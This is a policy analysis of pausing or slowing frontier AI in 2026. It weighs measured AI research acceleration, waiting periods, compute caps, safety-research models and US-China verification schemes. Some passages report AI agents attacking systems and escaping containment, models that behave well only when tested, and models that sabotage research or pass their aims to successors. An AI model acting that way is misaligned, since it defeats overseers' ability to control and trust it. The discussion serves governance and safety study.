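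METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even at Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The speed-up also surprised well-informed people such as Greenblatt, who had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

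AI progress can speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the newer acceleration is in addition to that one. But another new technique could have contributed to the newer acceleration, and METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

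In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who is at METR but didn't work on the assessment, estimates how much help from AI it would take to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If each normally supplies half of a year's progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes.

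Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, which seems to support Cotra's guess, though surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it had little bearing on the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

Tadepalli objects instead that growth in the chips Anthropic uses for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but that does not rule out a role for research compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling both labour and research compute would triple software progress, without the need for a tenfold gain in labour. Tadepalli calculates that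 AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra research compute is counted. The acceleration would still be real, but limiting research compute would do more to slow it.

### Anthropic's threshold and evidence from elsewhere

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI.

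Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large gain from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment and the company's policy that Anthropic has already crossed that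 threshold.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than METR's measurements, but it suggests that recursive self-improvement isn't confined to Anthropic.

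Still, writing code faster doesn't speed up progress much when something else, such as chips or good ideas, is scarce. Research judgement may also be scarce. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes new tests that METR's researchers report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to measure, so it helps much more with code and mathematics than with choosing what to study next.

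### The argument for stopping now

People who want a freeze can argue that progress will accelerate, that safeguards and defences won't keep pace, and that there may never be a clearer moment to stop.

Cotra notes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. The objection is that the extrapolation assumes the speed-up will compound, which is the point in dispute. A shortage of chips, slow experiments and poor judgement could all make the gains shrink with each round. A single year of data from one company can't settle whether they will.

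However, even without an explosion, a single lasting doubling of the pace would be enough to cause trouble. In the earlier example, a new dangerous capability appeared every 6 months, and on average three were in circulation without an adequate defence. If they appear every 3 months, the number rises to six. Faster progress can also make each advance riskier. With the invented figures used earlier for state and step risk, going from one capability level a year to two raises the cumulative hazard per level from 0.05 to 0.085.

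Stronger AI could also speed up defence, which is the main objection to the claim that safeguards will fall behind. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. In the example, defenders could keep the number of unprotected capabilities at three if AI cut their preparation time from 24 months to 15. That seems possible when the task is finding and fixing flaws in a company's own code, but it is much harder when the task is installing air filters, passing laws or replacing old hospital computers, because people and materials limit how fast that work can be done.

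If AI helps most with work that is easy to score, it will speed up capability research more than safety research. A program can measure whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, but often nobody can write one that measures whether a model is trustworthy. The tests that METR's staff rejected are an example of work that is hard to score, and designing good evaluations is a large part of making AI safe. Lifland calls the companies' plans to accelerate safety research with AI "nebulous". Models may well get better at such work, but capabilities could advance a long way in the meantime.

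Anthropic's experience this year supports the claim that no clearer stopping point will come, which Häggström illustrates with fog at the Grand Canyon. The company said publicly in August that it had not reached a twofold speedup, and by November METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the warning line. Kinniment and colleagues write in their paper's full title that the relevant capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". If a company can take months to notice that it has crossed a threshold while its progress is speeding up, a plan to stop at the next threshold may mean stopping somewhere beyond it.

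*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that the same uncertainty is a reason not to freeze, because nobody can time a pause to match the most critical period without knowing when it will come. Stopping too early would hold the world at a stage where safety work achieves less, and would keep people from learning when the critical period is. The essay prefers limits that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. This is a good objection to a short freeze with a fixed date, but a weaker one to stopping until someone can show that the next step is safe. Uncertainty is also a problem for adjustable limits, since someone has to notice the danger in time to tighten them.

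### Weaker brakes and how much time they gain

Several proposals target only the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A waiting period would bar a company from using a new frontier model to improve later models until some time after the new model finishes training. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and lets an agency lengthen it. Anthropic has its own 14-day wait. A research compute cap would limit the share of its chips a company may use to make models more capable. Governments could also bar models above a set capability level from doing AI research, however long ago they finished training.

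The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time some of these would gain, using a mathematical model of how AI automates its own development.

| Brake | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks; 4 weeks | Superhuman AI researcher; top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60 to 90 day wait | 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | Superhuman AI researcher; top-expert-dominating AI |
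| 15% cap on research compute | 1 year | Intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid self-improvement |

Lifland's figures for waiting periods are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. For the 60 to 90 day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous, because Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its models in many small steps might escape the rule. The 14-day figures are based on the wait continuing throughout the period of rapid automation, but Anthropic has promised it only as an experiment.

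Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the same project's latest model of AI progress, with superintelligence (ASI) as the end point. A 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because each AI system helps build the next, so a late one delays its successor too. They are still short because researchers keep working with the previous system, which is only slightly worse. These results fit Lifland's, but both rely on the same model of progress, so any mistakes in it would affect both.

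The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the delayed run can use what the researchers learn while they wait. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but it would have to be five times higher to reach two weeks.

A cap on research compute has a stronger effect because it limits the experiments as well as the AI that helps with them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research. Reducing that to 15% would leave the researchers with less than a quarter of the computing power they had. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would slow by a factor of about 1.9 if only the experiments lost computing power, and by up to 4.3 if research labour shrank in the same proportion. The second figure is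 an upper limit because the cut would reduce the labour done by AI but not the labour done by humans.

Larsen and Dean call their estimate of a one-year delay rough, and it assumes the cap starts in January 2027. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

Any of these limits would also need inspections, because a company could label capability research as safety research or run a forbidden model on chips that nobody was watching. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period, which doesn't mention chips, requires a verified account of what all the company's chips are doing. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish such accounts, perhaps every two weeks, and that outside auditors check them. They count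 any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that many cases are borderline. They think auditors using extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period keeps the newest models out of the research process for longer. Keeping those models out also has a safety benefit beyond the delay, they argue, because a model that isn't allowed to do AI research can't sabotage it or train its successor to share its aims. A nine-month wait would therefore give people nine months to discover that something is wrong with the model.

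Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His 60-day wait would gain about four months, by Gould and Bostock's estimate. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of almost six months, and a nine-month wait would gain about a year and a half. A one-year freeze would gain a year, unless methods or chips accumulated during the freeze and let progress catch up afterwards. A strict research cap or a long waiting period might therefore gain as much time as a short freeze while models kept improving.

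A hospital that needs reliable automatic repairs would be better off with stronger models than with a freeze, but those models may also increase the danger from biological attacks, because they could supply the judgement that attackers lack. If a waiting period covers only a company's internal research, customers could be using the model, for good or ill, while the company's own developers are still waiting.

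## What the time gained could buy

Amodei writes that when people called for a pause in 2023, the question was always what they would do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception, cheating or hacking, so studying those problems on them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong and how to build it well. He would use the time mainly for alignment research, but adds that slower progress would also let the public deliberate about how society should use AI.

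### Research on frozen models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make safety research worse. Engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they need to see a fault, try a correction and check the result. A pause would interrupt that process by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose considered well aligned already. Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought that work did very little to help align powerful AI, and expected a pause to bring another "winter" in which false ideas would take hold because nobody could test them.

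Events since 2023 have weakened this argument. Studying only well-aligned models would waste researchers' time, but the attacks by OpenAI's agents and by Claude Mythos 5 showed that the models of 2026 are not well aligned. Researchers can study the causes of such behaviour and test remedies on the models that showed it. The years before 2020 are also a poor comparison, because a freeze now would leave researchers with agents that write software and break into networks. Belrose stresses that researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. They could do this with a frozen model too.

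A remedy that works on this year's models may fail on stronger ones. A model that is better at recognising tests might behave well only during them, and researchers would need such a model to find out. Belrose also considers alignment and capability research almost inseparable, because training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful. A freeze that banned all retraining would therefore stop much safety work. Existing models could do some of the rest. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the safety research, helps a lot, though much of it is hard to score, and AI is still weak at such work.

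### A pause now or a pause later

*Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, describes a "surgical pause" as an alternative to stopping at once. Alignment research benefits from experiments on advanced models, so a pause does more good once those models exist.

Bostrom distinguishes the period before a fully capable system exists from the period after it exists but before its developers deploy it widely. In the first, researchers can study only weaker predecessors, and he expects moderate progress. In the second, they can probe the system itself under controlled conditions, test safeguards on its actual parameters and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, progress at roughly the pace of the first period for several years, and very slow progress after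 that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of research removes 2% of the remaining risk now and would remove 8% during the windfall. Three months of research during the windfall would then achieve as much as twelve months now, leaving 78% of the risk. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing, usually for some months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause is short partly because the windfall runs out and partly because he counts the people who die of disease and old age during the wait, so someone concerned only with catastrophe would wait longer. He warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later pause that would help more.

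Developers could also use the time to learn how risky the finished system is. In one of Bostrom's models, they run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the risk that remains. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four times out of five. Such tests expose very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, developers who use the results to decide when to launch do better in the model than those who choose a date in advance.

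A freeze that began at the end of 2026 would come before the windfall for preventing loss of control to a superintelligence, although Amodei's "gold mine" suggests that some of the benefit arrives early. Many of the systems that could be misused already exist, so engineers who want to stop a model from helping hackers can test their filters on the same model that hackers want to use. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports starting now on safeguards against misuse, even if the best time to pause for alignment comes later. Carlsmith suggests not saving all the time for the end, because people need long enough at each stage of development to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. That might require several stops.

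### Dividing the chips

Gan models what a company could achieve with extra time. The company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger from every later model. The hazard in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

so adding 0.69 to S halves it.

Gan's scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's computing power doubles every six months, with 50% used for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A month of safety research at the 5% level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, because half of the learning needs no chips dedicated to safety and the other half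 grows only with the square root of safety's share of the chips. Moving every chip to safety research would make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Gan's main alternative is to learn first and then develop. The company puts every chip into safety research for a year while capability stands still, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the original research programme needs an eighth of the chips instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

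Gan calculates that 8% risk by assuming that safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main estimate. At the main estimate, the risk is 2%. But the five-year figure doesn't show the severe interruption at the start, when customers receive nothing for 30 months. Most proposals for a freeze would keep existing models in use. The table compares this plan with milder ones, all at the main estimate of productivity. Each alternative to full speed delays some level of capability by about a year. The shares for the two pauses apply only while the pause lasts.

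| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, freed chips go to customers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 12-month pause, freed chips go to safety research | 0% | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| No pause, fixed shares throughout | 7.7% | 25% | 67.3% | 16% |
| Learn first, then develop | 0%, then 12.5% | 100%, then 87.5% | 0% | 2% |

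The first option Lifland and colleagues describe, giving all the chips to customers, gains little in Gan's scenario. Slow, continuous development with a large safety budget does slightly better than a complete pause, and it leaves customers a larger share of the chips than full-speed development does. In this scenario, how the company uses its chips matters more than whether frontier development stops completely.

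Some of the benefit doesn't require delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, while capability research continues at full speed. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received before the end of the 18 months.

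Gan also examines Belrose's worry that safety and capability research overlap. If a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advanced capability, a pause devoted to safety research would reduce the risk by 49 percentage points instead of 55. That is a modest loss, though the overlap could be larger.

### What a month's pause is worth

A month's pause adds safety knowledge but also exposes people to the current model for another month. Gan writes the net benefit as

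v = m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the scenario A is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk, and w is only 0.00235. If safety research keeps its usual 5% of the chips, m is 0.086 and the month saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

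| Use of chips during the pause | Hazard saved by a month at the start | When a pause begins to add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to customers | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Capability research's share goes to safety research | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

The first month of a pause is worth more than four times as much when the freed chips go to safety research as when they go to customers. A pause that gives them all to customers still has some value because the company learns from watching its models in use.

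Late in the scenario, a pause increases the risk however the company uses its chips. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Just before the end, a one-month pause would carry roughly a 45% chance of catastrophe if nobody learned anything during it.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, because his pause comes before the new system goes into wide use, while Gan's state hazard comes from having the model in the world. A late pause would be much safer if developers could keep the finished system contained, which OpenAI failed to do twice in 2026.

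Gan also tests Bostrom's idea that later research is more productive. If productivity triples by the end of the scenario, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best date to start the pause moves to about month 9, but waiting improves the result by only 3 percentage points. In a 36-month scenario with the same assumptions, the best date is month 26 and the gain is about 6 points. Bostrom's windfall might be larger than a tripling, which would strengthen the case for waiting. Gan's month zero is also somewhat in the future, since AI has not yet completely taken over software engineering.

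### How much rests on judgement

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements and says they are not estimates. The group put the risk at 75% under full speed and at about 40% if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the risk comes out at 40%. The model can't show that a pause works, because Gan fitted it to a judgement that one would. It is more useful for comparing ways to spend the time a pause would provide.

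Other people think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers, which gave median estimates of 5 to 10%.

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. If it removed none, the fixed shares in the table would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because slower progress means longer exposure to each model. Even moderately disappointing research would make a one-year delay too short to meet a strict safety limit. In Gan's example, the limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and the final model's hazard has to fall by a factor of 57 to meet it, which takes 5.8 halvings. With every chip in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs about 17 of the 30 months it has. If research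 were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the halvings alone would take longer than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline.

Amodei is optimistic about what careful work can achieve. In his November essay he argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed but depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The disagreement matters for a freeze because extra time helps little if researchers are working on methods that can't succeed.

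### Adding misuse to the calculation

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control. Misuse of existing models would add a hazard that continues throughout a pause. Call it u₀ a month during the pause and u₁ a month once development has finished. As in the adapted version of Binder's condition, only the difference between them counts, so the value of a month's pause becomes

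v = m × A − w − (u₀ − u₁).

The case for a pause is weakest if advanced AI would end misuse completely, which makes u₁ zero. The earlier illustrative figure for a human-caused epidemic under a freeze was 0.7% a year, or about 0.0006 a month. Even if every such epidemic counted as heavily as a permanent loss of control, a month's pause at the start of the scenario would save 0.117, about 200 times as much as the epidemic hazard would add. If the full-speed risk were 10% instead of 75%, the month would save about 0.009, still about 15 times as much.

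Misuse matters more if safety research is less productive. If safety research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes and the full-speed risk were 10%, a month's pause would save about 0.0007, and the epidemic hazard would cancel most of that. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely would reach a similar result, and whether a pause makes sense to them depends largely on the difference between u₀ and u₁. If stronger models would make epidemics more likely, as they might for some years, u₁ is higher than u₀ and misuse becomes a reason to pause.

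How the chips are used matters here too. If they all went to customers during a pause, existing models would become cheaper and more widely available, including to criminals, so u₀ might rise. Using the chips for safety research instead would avoid that, but it would also give honest defenders less computing power than they could have had.

A government would have to count cyberattacks and smaller epidemics separately from the risk of permanent catastrophe, but they could be a good reason to strengthen defences even where they hardly change that risk.

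### Safety research and societal defence

Alignment knowledge does nothing to stop a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards. Protection against that person depends on how well society is prepared. Gan's formula could include this as a second stock, D, for defence:

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S) + misuse hazard × e^(−D).

Safety research raises S and needs researchers, chips and access to strong models. Patched software, cleaner indoor air and better identity checks raise D, and they need maintainers, builders, laws and money. Neither kind of work requires training a frontier model, and the two compete for few of the same resources, so a freeze could give time for both.

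Alignment research and societal defence run on different timescales, however. The company in Gan's scenario halves the danger from its models in about three months by using all its chips for safety research. No city could refit its schools and hospitals that fast. A brief pause just before the most dangerous step could therefore help alignment a great deal and add almost nothing to D. Societal defence benefits more from an early start and a long period of slower progress, provided somebody pays for the work.

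### Anthropic's paused releases

Anthropic is trying a limited version of this now. Amodei announced in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Engineers can attack their own systems, study what gets through and retrain the filters. They can do this without waiting for a stronger model because they already have the models they need to protect.

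The pause on releases ends when Anthropic's filters are good enough, which makes it better designed for safety than a stop with an arbitrary end date. It is also easier to judge than a pause for alignment, since testers can count how many forbidden requests succeed and how many harmless ones the filters block. But Anthropic itself decides when the filters are good enough, and it has a commercial reason to decide soon.

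*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company delayed its next training run because it first wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights.

Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. That may matter more than the six-week delay. In Gan's terms, Anthropic has gained little time but raised the share of its effort that goes to safety.

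Holding back new models keeps them from hospitals and software maintainers as well as from criminals, unless Anthropic gives the defenders separate access. Better filters will protect people only while the adaptation buffer lasts.

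## Whether a freeze would hold, and what happens when it ends

A freeze gains time only if everyone who could build stronger models obeys it. A single company can stop scaling whenever its managers choose, and a government can order every company in its country to stop. A worldwide freeze would need the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres. A wider freeze could last longer but would be harder to arrange.

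### When one company stops

No single company has enough chips to hold back frontier AI by stopping on its own. *Why America Wins*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, probably the most of any company, and that OpenAI has 5 to 10%.

A company that stops does little to change the others' reasons for continuing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across all mental work). Safety makes catastrophe less likely if AGI arrives, but delays its arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.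 Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose AGI has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Otherwise, it is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while losing to a rival is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Dropping out doesn't protect a firm if a rival builds AGI anyway, so each firm would rather win, although all of them would be better off if nobody built it.

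Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. If one company froze and its chips and researchers went to its rivals, the effect might be a little like a merger, since fewer firms would share the same resources. But the company most likely to freeze is one that worries about safety, and its rivals may worry less.

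### How long the American lead would last

Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months. If every American company halted development, they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in America. Taking a year to close a six-month gap would mean progressing at half America's former speed. A halt by the leader would therefore also slow its followers, as long as they depend on copying.

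Scher and colleagues are less optimistic. They expect a pause by the United States alone to gain about six months, and even a joint American and Chinese halt to gain only a couple of years before a company in a third country caught up.

Better security could also extend the US lead, which would give an American freeze more time before China caught up. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggled chips and stolen methods could leave China one to two years behind instead of four to five. The two sources differ on the size of the gap, but both hold that copying narrows it.

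Lifland and colleagues add that American companies can't yet keep out a determined state's spies. If the companies race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. If China still began to catch up, American companies could speed up again. On these estimates, a freeze by one country could last about a year. During that time, existing capabilities would keep spreading to criminals.

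The US government's power to restrict models was tested on a small scale in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

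The government could therefore probably impose a release ban quickly under existing law. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and it worked because the models ran on the company's servers and the company obeyed. A training ban would be harder to enforce, since customers notice when a model disappears but can't see what a company runs on its chips. The episode also shows how much discretion officials already have. Lifland and colleagues point out that a limit on computing power applies to every frontier company equally, which makes it hard for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

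### The response from Beijing and Washington

Amodei's September essay called for cooperating with China while restricting its access to AI computing power. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing AI development will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

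Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called for a slowdown the same weekend. The foreign ministry replied to all three that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" serve no one's interest and that countries should develop AI openly together, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

President Trump rejected a slowdown too. A TechRadar feature by Benedict Collins, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, quotes him as saying the United States leads China in AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the same feature, the security consultant John Strand says slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

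Strand is describing what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one half. Inspections can make a freeze possible by raising p, even if neither government becomes less selfish. But if a government values winning alone above mutual restraint, as Trump's remark suggests he might, confidence that the other side will hold back isn't enough, and the agreement also needs penalties.

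In *The Suicide Region*, Tan considers why countries speed up despite that danger. In standard investment theory, great uncertainty is a reason to wait. Tan instead models AI as a race in which each country fears the other will move first, and losses from failure can far exceed the money invested.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. A September summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI incidents and plans for a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At another summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*,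 2026), though the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting.

None of this commits either country to slow down. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. That could be useful even if the leaders never agree to a freeze, because inspection methods take years to develop. Export controls lengthen the American lead, which would let the US freeze alone for longer before China caught up, but they also give China a reason to see a joint freeze as a trap.

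### MIRI's agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is meant to work between countries that distrust each other. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later, and a technical body would organise inspections.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation, which inspectors can measure. They set the cap low, at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous and because better methods will make every permitted run more powerful. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve medium-sized runs in person, and developers could use only training techniques from an approved list.

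Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could watch a data centre with cameras, measure its power use, and rerun some of its declared work to check the results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference, so a company could still serve its customers but not train a large model.

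The restrictions on research exist because better methods would gradually make both the cap and the inspections ineffective. Scher and colleagues would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. They also suggest incentives for AI researchers similar to those offered after the Soviet Union collapsed, when an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work.

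The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They argue that leaders could end a long halt early if alignment proved easier than expected.

### Secret projects and military sites

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the cap. The table scales this up to hidden clusters of other sizes, using the training computation of Kimi K2.5 and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's.

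| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the cap | Time to match Kimi K2.5's run | Time to match Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 1.9 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 weeks | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 1 week | 1.6 years |

A country could therefore break the cap with a cluster that inspectors might never find, but a run as large as Grok 4's would need a much bigger cluster. This protection depends on the research ban. If researchers working in secret made training three times as efficient each year for three years, 1,000 chips could match the result of Grok 4's run in about seven months. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI using ordinary computers.

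To catch secret projects, the proposal relies on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and surprise visits called challenge inspections. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's request, and could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

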